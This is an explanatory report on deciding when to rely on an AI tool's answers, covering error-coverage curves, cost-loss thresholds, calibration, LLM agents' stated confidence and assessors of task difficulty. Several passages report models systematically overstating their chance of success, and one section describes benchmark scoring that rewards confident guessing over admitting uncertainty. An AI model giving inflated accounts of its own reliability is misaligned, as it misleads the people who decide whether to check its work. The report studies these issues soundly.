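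An office that doesn't yet know its costs can still judge how useful a signal is by plotting an *error-coverage curve*. The office uses the signal to rank past cases from most to least promising, lets the tool handle only the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and records the share of handled cases with errors at each step. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this framing to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

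In the contract example, the tool's error rate is 30% when it handles only the short contracts (50% coverage) and 60% when it handles all of them. With a useless signal, the error rate would be 60% at every level of coverage, while with a perfect one it would stay at zero up to 40% coverage and then rise to 60% at full coverage.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes this as the average of the error rates among the top one case, the top two, the top three and so on. The area is 0.60 for the useless signal, 0.39 for contract length and 0.23 for the perfect signal. Lower is better, but the area depends on how reliable the tool is as well as how good the signal is. A different tool that was right on 80% of contracts would score 0.20 with no signal, and so would seem better than this tool with a perfect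 signal. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the area that a perfect ranking of the same tool's answers would give.

A single point on the curve can be more useful than the area under it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen-7B, on school science questions and compared two signals for choosing which ones it should answer: the average likelihood the model assigned to the words of its answer, and the model's own judgment of whether the answer was correct. When the model answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 37% with the first signal and 27% with the second. The difference was far larger for a user who could accept at most 10% errors, since the model could then answer fewer than 1% of the questions with the first signal and 46% with the second.

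A tool's accuracy on the cases it answers means little without its coverage, the share of cases it answers, because a vendor can raise accuracy by having the tool decline most of the work. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares systems at the same coverage. Matching coverage is especially important when evaluating a model trained to decline questions, because it may offer only one level of coverage, while a confidence score lets users choose any level.

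The curve also shows how many errors reach the finished work. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a database of battery tests, accepts an AI's data entries above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the overall share of wrong entries is the error rate among accepted entries times the coverage. An office that accepted every short contract unchecked would have errors in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of all its contracts. This calculation suits an organisation that wants to meet a target error rate with as little review as possible, while the three-zone rule suits one that can estimate what an error costs.

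### Ranking the cases and placing the threshold

The contract example also shows what discrimination and calibration are each worth. Throughout the table, the tool is right on 70% of short contracts and 10% of long ones. Only its stated confidence varies, and the office follows the three-zone rule as if that confidence were accurate.

| Stated for short contracts | Stated for long contracts | What the office does | Average cost (minutes) |
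|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | everything by hand | 60 |
| 70% | 10% | checks short, long by hand | 50.2 |
| 95% | 60% | short unchecked, checks long | 77.6 |
| 45% | 5% | everything by hand | 60 |

The figures in the first row are right on average but don't distinguish the cases the tool gets right from those it gets wrong, so they save no time. The last three rows rank the contracts identically, with an AUROC of 0.81, but only the figures in the second row save time. Overconfident figures leave the office worse off than if it had discarded the tool or checked everything. Underconfident figures leave a useful ranking unused. If the office corrects the figures in the last two rows against past results, it gets the full saving.

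Kiyani and colleagues call the useful property of calibrated scores *sharpness*, meaning that the scores often fall near 0 or 1. They tested it by having a language model solve small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With the resource-intensive check applied to every step, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles, using 5.32 checks per puzzle. It solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks when only the doubtful steps were checked, and 33.6% with the score alone. On the hardest mathematics problems, the scores were less decisive and each check saved reduced accuracy more. Going from 2.8 checks per problem to 2 lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%.

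The probabilities only have to be accurate enough to show which side of 48% and 89% a contract falls on. If a threshold is 80%, for example, it makes no difference whether a case stands at 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Errors near a threshold do matter, and they may differ between kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An office could set one threshold for leases and another for supply contracts if it had enough past cases of each.

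### The same forecast, different users

Meteorologists have a simple model of how much a forecast is worth to its user. A fruit grower can pay *C* to protect the crop from frost, and loses *L* if frost comes and the crop is unprotected. When the chance of frost is 30%, leaving the crop unprotected costs 0.3 × *L* on average, so protection is worthwhile if *C* is less than that. In general, the grower should act when the forecast probability exceeds *C*/*L*. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives this rule and lists estimates of the ratio from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and about 0.13 for gritting winter roads.

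Checking an AI tool's answer is a kind of protection. In the contract example, checking takes 12 minutes and saves an average of 112 minutes when the answer is wrong, a ratio of 0.11. The office should therefore check when the chance of an error exceeds 11%, which is when the chance that the answer is right falls below the 89% cut-off.

Forecasters score a forecast's value on a scale where 1 is the saving from a perfect forecast and 0 is the best the user could do knowing only how often the event happens. Richardson used this scale to score a single yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. The value depended on the user's ratio, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. Users with very low ratios do best to take protection every day, since the forecast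 sometimes misses rain, and those with very high ratios do best never to take it, since false alarms would waste money.

Forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of users, because each user could choose how high the probability had to be before acting. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, found the same pattern for summer rain in Europe. The probabilities came from many runs of the weather model and so contained more information than the yes-or-no forecasts, which means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving a percentage. Palmer and Richardson note that attaching past error rates to the single forecast improved it, but that it was still less useful than the probability forecasts in the medium range.

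The time saved by knowing a contract's length also depends on how much time an office loses to a missed error, even though the AUROC is 0.81 in every office. If a missed error loses the office 60 minutes, the signal saves nothing, because the office accepts everything unchecked. It saves 8.8 minutes per contract at 100 minutes and 9.8 at 200, but only 0.8 at 500, because the short contracts barely pass the 69% cut-off. At 1,000 minutes it again saves nothing, because the office does everything by hand.

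In Richardson's example of how summary scores can mislead, forecasts of heavy rain scored 0.65 on a measure based on the AUROC and 0.06 on another common measure, the Brier skill score. The first is close to the forecasts' value to the best-placed user, and the second is their average value to users spread evenly across all possible ratios. A buyer who sees a high AUROC for an AI tool's confidence therefore knows that somebody could benefit from it, but has to use the office's own costs to find out whether the office would.

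These values also hold only if each user has found the right threshold. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that the actual value may be lower if conditions change or if the user set the threshold from too few past cases. Users can test for this by choosing thresholds on one set of cases to meet several target error rates, then measuring how far the error rates on new cases miss those targets, as *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* does.

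### When people stop heeding warnings

When the cost-loss ratio is low, warnings should be frequent, and most will be false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith studied what happens when false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. In their version of the fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 and an attack costs $600, a ratio of 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

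Suppose the share of villagers who respond equals the warning threshold, so that 10% respond if the boy cries wolf whenever the risk reaches 10%, and everyone responds if he waits until he is certain. If every level of risk is equally common and responding is cheap compared with the loss, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. With the village's costs, it is about 59%. By Roulston and Smith's formula, the average cost at that threshold is about $199 per occasion, compared with $276 at a threshold of 10%. If everyone responded to every warning, a threshold of 10% would cost only $57. Raising the threshold therefore recovers some of what poor compliance loses, but less than half.

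A higher threshold can cut costs by more than half when the ratio is 0.01 and false alarms only mildly put users off, but it saves less than 5% when dangerous events are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith chose the link between false alarms and compliance for illustration and say that the real one is poorly understood, so an office shouldn't copy the 58%. But if a tool flags every answer with an 11% chance of error and clerks start to dismiss the flags, flagging fewer answers may catch more errors.

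### Information the person doesn't already have

The savings calculated so far are upper limits because they assume that people use the signal in the best possible way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information under the same assumption and notes that people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight. The value also depends on what the person already knows. If the clerk has noticed that the tool fails on long contracts, a confidence score that only tracks length adds nothing.

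Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure this added value in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They use a record of people's decisions, the signal and the true outcomes to calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do by learning from both the decisions and the signal than from the decisions alone. The method works because any information people have used should show up as a pattern in their decisions.

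In one experiment, 421 people guessed house prices alone and then with one of two AIs, which had similar average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first AI used two facts about each house that the experimenters had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. By Guo and colleagues' measure, it could add more than twice as much as the second to people's own guesses, but it reduced their errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the second. This advantage came from the group who saw highlights of where the AI had information that people lacked. In that group, the first AI reduced errors by 6.9 points and the second by 5.3. The averages imply that the second AI helped slightly more in the other groups. So the first AI's additional information was of little extra use until highlights showed people where it was.

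Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their final decisions contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

To use this method, an office needs past cases with known outcomes, a record of what people decided, and agreement on how bad each kind of mistake is. When that is uncertain, Guo and colleagues provide a way to test whether one signal is better than another across a family of payoffs. The ideal decision-maker also has to know how often each combination of signal and outcome occurs, which is hard to estimate from a few cases. The AI's advantage was built into the house-price experiment, so the experiment demonstrates the measure but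 doesn't show how large such advantages are in ordinary work.

Earlier, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated two ways in which people lose value when they choose between their own answer and an AI's. They may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. The researchers calculated the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. If the real people score lower, the difference comes from picking the wrong cases.

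In one of the reanalyzed experiments, published by Bansal and others in 2021, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the remaining loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering their overall trust in the AI would have recovered little of it. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker choosing between their answers would have done barely better than the AI alone.

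## Asking the tool how sure it is

Contract length was a useful signal because someone had noticed that the tool fails on long contracts. When nobody has found a feature like that, which is often the case, the obvious next step is to ask the tool how likely it is to be right. It can give a figure for every case, usually with little extra effort, but how much the figure helps depends heavily on the kind of work and how you ask.

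### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues waited until an agent had finished a task, told it to consider any errors or ambiguities it had met, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. A user can also ask before the work starts. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) showed models only the description of a task, asked for the probability of success, and averaged five replies to reduce random variation. During a long task, a user can ask after every step. A one-number reply costs very little, but the cost rises if the model has to study the case first. Kaddour and colleagues paid about $0.23 each time a model reviewed a finished software repair. Anyone who can put a question to the model can use this method, but it won't work with a product that only returns filled-in fields.

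Another method uses the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Software can average these probabilities over an answer with almost no extra computation. But the average mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For example, "Within 30 days" and "30 days after invoice" split the probability between them, even if both would be right. Many users also can't get these probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues write that standard access to models like GPT-4 or Claude doesn't expose them, and Li and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights for the same reason.

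The third method is to run the tool several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. If seven of eight runs find a 30-day payment term, in whatever words, that answer is probably safer to trust than if the eight runs produce five different terms. A common measure, semantic entropy, is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. Any user can do this, but the extra runs take time. For the contract tool, seven extra runs at 2 minutes each take 14 minutes, while a clerk can check the answer in 12. This method also misses any mistake that the tool makes every time.

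On hard web research, the cheapest method, asking the tool to state its confidence, usually worked best. Li and colleagues found that confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.70 for the best of four measures based on token probabilities. For two of the models, they also compared stated confidence with measures of agreement across eight runs. On one set of web searches, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92, and the best agreement measures had 0.86 and 0.84. Agreement did better only on a set of expert-level exam questions, where one model's AUROC was 0.82 for agreement and 0.74 for stated confidence.

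Developers who can inspect a model's computations can also judge how likely it is to be right from its internal representations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared signals of success in nine combinations of model and task environment. The best results in all nine came from methods that read these representations. Token probabilities were the worst at distinguishing successes from failures. An office that rents a model from a vendor can't see the representations, so it has to rely on stated confidence or repeated runs.

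### Estimates for software repairs

Stated confidence does much worse on programming. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to real software that automatic tests can grade. Three models attempted them, and for each attempt another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. That copy could read the software but couldn't change it or run the tests. It gave one estimate from the task alone and another after seeing the finished repair. In a third version, it had to look for bugs in the repair first. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROCs in brackets.

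| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The average estimates were all far too high. Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate after seeing its repairs was 77%. Its estimates beforehand were so close to 100% that they were little use for ranking the tasks. Large overestimates were also much more common than large underestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or more, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 30%.

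The AUROCs are slightly higher before the attempt than after it for all three models, but none of the differences is statistically significant. GPT's 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. One case does fit the suggestion that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model gave it a 45% chance of success and wrote that it would need the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy-looking repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

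Asking Claude partway through a task how sure it was didn't help much either. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell further on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). An office that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

Telling the model to look for bugs lowered the average estimates and cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good repairs (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so subtracting a fixed number from each estimate would have worked as well without the extra cost. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad repairs and 5 for good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and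 8. That suggests these two models found some real faults, although the differences could also be due to chance.

Agreement among the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When the models had to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

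### Sensible decisions from wrong estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied the same problem with older models and also tested whether they act on their estimates. They first had Llama, GPT and Claude models predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The instructions warned that wrongly predicting success would lead to a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and more capable models generally did no better on either measure, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell and the ranking appeared to improve.

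In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for a wrong one, and could decline any job. The researchers chose the tasks so that half were within every model's ability and half were beyond it, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. Before each decision, the model saw the results of the jobs it had already accepted.

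GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its ranking of the tasks hadn't improved, so the gain came from being more selective with the same information. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate stayed above the true 50%.

The decisions made sense given those estimates. Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time, and in each group a single cut-off in its stated confidence correctly predicted nearly all of its choices to accept or decline. The models were somewhat cautious, generally accepting only when they estimated better than even odds. The poor results therefore came mainly from the inflated estimates, and correcting them could improve the decisions. One limitation is that the researchers switched off the models'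 extended reasoning in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while estimating its chances.

The third experiment allowed reasoning. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked through 499 software repairs and gave an estimate after every action. The reasoning models did no better than the others. For four of the ten, the estimate after finishing ranked the tasks significantly better than the first one. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas in the study by Kaddour and colleagues a copy of Claude Opus that watched the work from outside grew less confident. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the point of view may not explain the difference. Still, a change in confidence during a run can't be read the same way in every set-up.

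Newer models tested in October 2026 were also overconfident. Suvarna and colleagues tested agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer's terminal, such as configuring a system or processing data. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of 100 tasks and by 15 points on a harder set of 89. Two models small enough to run on a consumer device overestimated theirs by more. Tmax-9B was too high by 22 points on the first set and 24 on the second, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but their actual success rates fell further.

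Two models can state the same confidence and have very different success rates. When asked to set up a login system for a network service, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance of success. In 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

Suvarna and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models 0.30 and 0.40. Using each model's true overall success rate as the probability for every task would have scored about 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. A user who knew only those rates could therefore have scored slightly better than GLM-5.2's own estimates, and beaten the small models' estimates by a wider margin.

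### Fifteen models over two years

To see whether the problem is going away, Rabanser and colleagues tested models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The OpenAI models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (with and without extra reasoning) and GPT-5.5. The Google models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and the Anthropic models were Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Each model ran every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which remained after the researchers discarded 24 that contained errors.

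Calibration improved most clearly in the Claude models, and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination improved only on τ-bench, and from a low base, perhaps because the simulated customers' replies give an agent clues about whether it is succeeding, while open web research doesn't. When each model could skip the tasks it was least sure of, most models' accuracy on τ-bench rose no more than if they had skipped tasks at random. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited, and only modestly.

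Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website by the same team, combines the results from both collections. Calibration errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.64 and AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent completed 80% of the tasks but had an AUROC of only 0.54, while the agent with the best AUROC completed about 75%. A buyer who plans to check only the doubtful cases might do better with the second agent, because its confidence gives some idea which cases those are.

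The five runs also showed how often the same agent succeeds at a task on one occasion and fails on another. On the (2*p* − 1)² score introduced earlier, a task that succeeds or fails in all five runs scores 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The agents' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and four of them scored 0.69. A score of 0.69 means that between 32% and 48% of the tasks had mixed results, and even at 0.87, between 14% and 20% did. The researchers had set the models' adjustable randomness to zero wherever they could, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

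This inconsistency limits how well any estimate made before a run can predict the result. If a task succeeds in three runs out of five, the best possible estimate is 60%, and the user still can't know which runs will fail. The newest of the 15 models came out in May 2026, so anyone choosing a later model needs new measurements.

### Why guessing pays, and training against it

Part of the explanation is how developers train and grade the models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has rarely seen. The researchers prove that this leads to errors even if the training text contains none. For instance, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect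 the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

This accounts for the errors but not the confident tone, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance does. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says when it is unsure, so developers who tune their models to these tests end up rewarding confident guesses. MIT News, in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models, where a lucky guess earns as much as a careful answer.

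Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring, because adding a few specialised tests of honesty would leave the incentive in place. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* quotes an instruction of the kind they propose. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 3, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The threshold is 75% because an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. The argument is convincing about which way the usual scoring pushes a model, but it doesn't measure how much of a given model's overconfidence comes from that scoring.

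The later stages of training can also make a model's probabilities less accurate while making its statements more truthful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) noted that developers were already using these stages to reduce false statements, with some loss of calibration.

Developers can instead reward accurate confidence directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The main reward for a stated confidence *c* was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when the model states its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns an average of 0.79, while stating 100% earns 0.70.

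The first tests used recordings of the untrained model in three simulated settings: household chores, a text adventure and an online shop. Training raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 for the chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 for the adventure and from 0.46 to 0.85 for the shop. Five other reward formulas worked about as well in the shop, so the exact formula seems to matter less than rewarding confidence at all.

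The length of the agent's work explains some of this gain. A prediction based only on how many steps the agent had taken and how much text it had written reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, which beat the trained model's confidence in two of the three settings. After a statistical correction for both factors, the trained model's AUROCs were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 for the untrained model. Training therefore added information beyond these two factors, but a user could have got a good part of the benefit by counting steps.

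Hathidara also trained the model while it carried out the household chores. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The AUROC in the first few steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This helps more with deciding which cases to refer to a person than with deciding whether to try again.

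### Correcting the figures against past results

Most offices can't retrain a model, but they can replace its stated confidence with its success rate on past cases where it was about as confident. They group cases with similar confidence because few may share exactly the same confidence figure.

Suppose the office asks the contract tool for its confidence before each of 200 runs, one per contract, which takes almost no time. A clerk then finds out which answers were right. The stated confidence averages 82%, but only 80 of the answers, or 40%, are right. The last two columns use the earlier time estimates, with 200 minutes lost for each missed error, and the resulting cut-offs, under which the office does the work by hand below 48% and accepts the tool's answer unchecked above 89%.

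| Stated confidence | Past contracts | Right | Corrected figure | What the office should do | Average cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 40 | 28 | 70% | use the tool and check | 40.4 |
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 50% | use the tool and check | 58 |
| 80% | 60 | 16 | 27% | do it by hand | 60 |
| 60% | 40 | 6 | 15% | do it by hand | 60 |

If the office trusted the stated figures, it would accept the answers in the first two groups unchecked and check the rest. That would take an average of 84.3 minutes per contract, compared with 60 by hand. With the corrected figures, the average is 55.5 minutes, a saving of only 4.5 minutes per contract, even though the stated confidence has an AUROC of about 0.73 in this example, close to the best in the Princeton results. The correction prevents a large loss, but how much time the office saves depends on how well the tool ranks its cases.

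The record must be large enough to show which side of a threshold each group's success rate falls on. With 28 right answers out of 40, the first group's true rate probably lies between 55% and 82%, and the office should check those answers whatever the rate is within that range. With 30 out of 60, the second group's rate could be from about 38% to 62%, so the office can't be sure that the tool is worth using there. The choice matters little for now, because at 50% the tool saves only 2 minutes per contract. If a group with higher stated confidence has a lower success rate than the group below it, the office probably has too few cases or a tool that doesn't rank them well, and it should merge the two groups.

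With a smaller record, the office can fit a smooth curve instead of using groups. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a probability. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling fixed GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration but couldn't improve its weak ranking. Gemini's estimates before the attempt are even harder to correct. When nearly every task gets 99%, the office has only one group and can learn only how often the tool succeeds overall.

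A correction applies only to the model, question wording and kind of work it was based on. Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its average estimate for the same repairs from 73% to 61%, so a table built with one wording would mislead an office that switched to the other. The direction of the error can also change with a new model. Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA, so an office that lowered its estimates, as it had for an overconfident model, would make them less accurate.

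## Predicting success from the task, from other models and from experience

An office can also predict where a tool will succeed without asking the tool, by looking at how it did on similar cases, how other models do on the same case, or what experienced users expect.

### Past results by kind of case

The 200 contracts that the office used to correct the tool's stated confidence can also show which kinds of contract the tool handles well. Suppose a clerk notes whether each contract is short or long and whether its scan is clean or poor. The costs and the cut-offs of 48% and 89% are the same as before.

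| Kind of contract | Past contracts | Right | Success rate | What the office should do | Average cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clean scan | 60 | 54 | 90% | use the tool and check | 22.8 |
| Short, poor scan | 40 | 16 | 40% | do it by hand | 60 |
| Long, clean scan | 60 | 9 | 15% | do it by hand | 60 |
| Long, poor scan | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | do it by hand | 60 |

Sorting by scan quality as well as length raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.89 but saves only a further 1.4 minutes per contract, lowering the average over all 200 contracts from 50.2 minutes to 48.8. The saving is small because adding scan quality changes what the office does with just a fifth of the contracts, and on those the tool was only slightly worse than hand work.

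Sixty contracts are too few to be sure that skipping the check in the first row is worthwhile. The 90% success rate would justify it, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. Skipping the check would save 6.4 minutes per contract at 95% and lose 10.4 at 80%.

The record doesn't show how well the tool does on kinds of contract that aren't in it. Suppose the office starts to receive leases, and the tool gets only 30% of the short, clean ones right. Using the tool and checking its output would then take 75.6 minutes for each of those leases, but the table would still give 22.8.

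### Assessors

Each new fact about the contracts splits the record into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no facts would make 1,024 kinds of contract, far more than the 200 contracts on record. A statistical model can avoid this problem by estimating the effect of each fact from all the contracts together. Researchers call such a model an *assessor*. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines an assessor as a model that takes descriptions of an AI system and a case, and gives the probability of each possible result. If a result can only be right or wrong, researchers score the assessor with the AUROC or the Brier score.

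To train an assessor, the office needs the results of individual cases. A vendor's overall success rate isn't enough. Individual results can be expensive to collect for agents: Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put the average cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software repairs, at $350 to $500. They wanted to predict results on new tasks without paying for more runs, and borrowed a method from the design of school exams called item response theory. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale, so that

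probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Ge and colleagues used past results to estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. On their scale, an agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one point higher and 27% when it is one point lower. They then trained a model to predict a new task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a correct solution.

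Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that this approach had an AUROC of 0.84 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 0.79 with the description alone. The lower figure is more relevant to a user, who doesn't have a correct solution before the work is done.

Even 0.79 may be too optimistic for someone with a single tool. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) combined the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.715, because stronger agents succeeded more often. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.81, although this can't show which of two tasks from the same benchmark is harder. The figures from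 Ge and colleagues also combine many agents, so part of their predictor's success probably comes from knowing which agents are better. That doesn't help an office that has already chosen its tool and needs to know which tasks are harder.

Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well they could rank the tasks within a benchmark by difficulty, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. They had one model write out its reasoning about each task, and measured how uncertain other models were about each next word of that reasoning. Their assessor combined this uncertainty with other facts about the task. The correlation was 0.40 when the assessor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on benchmarks it had not trained on. The length of the task description alone gave 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. They estimate that the method uses 25 times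 fewer tokens than running each task ten times to find out how hard it is.

Krsteski and Meyer also suggest looking into tasks that turn out much harder or easier than predicted. An unexpectedly hard task may be impossible as written or wrongly graded, while an unexpectedly easy one may have appeared in the model's training data. In an office, repeated failures on contracts that look easy could mean that the scans are faulty or that the clerk is misjudging the answers.

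How well an assessor performs also depends on the model it is assessing. *PredictaBoard* (2025) therefore proposes ranking models and assessors in pairs, so that developers get credit for making a model whose failures are easy to predict.

### Capability profiles

An assessor trained on one office's contracts is little help in predicting an AI tool's success on other work. Tešić and colleagues point out that what the assessor learns depends on the mix of cases in its training data, and it may learn implausible patterns, such as that the tool succeeds on easy and hard cases but not on those in between. A *capability profile* is meant to apply better to new tasks. It lists how well a system does at several general abilities, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, so that a user can compare them with what a new task demands.

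*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives instructions for rating any question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how much work a question involves and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a common question. A language model used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets half of the questions right. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 is probably too hard for it, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is 2.

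To improve predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on the demand ratings and on how hard each question was to guess. They compared it with an assessor that used a numerical summary of the question's wording and with a language model trained to predict success from the full text. The table shows the average AUROC over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

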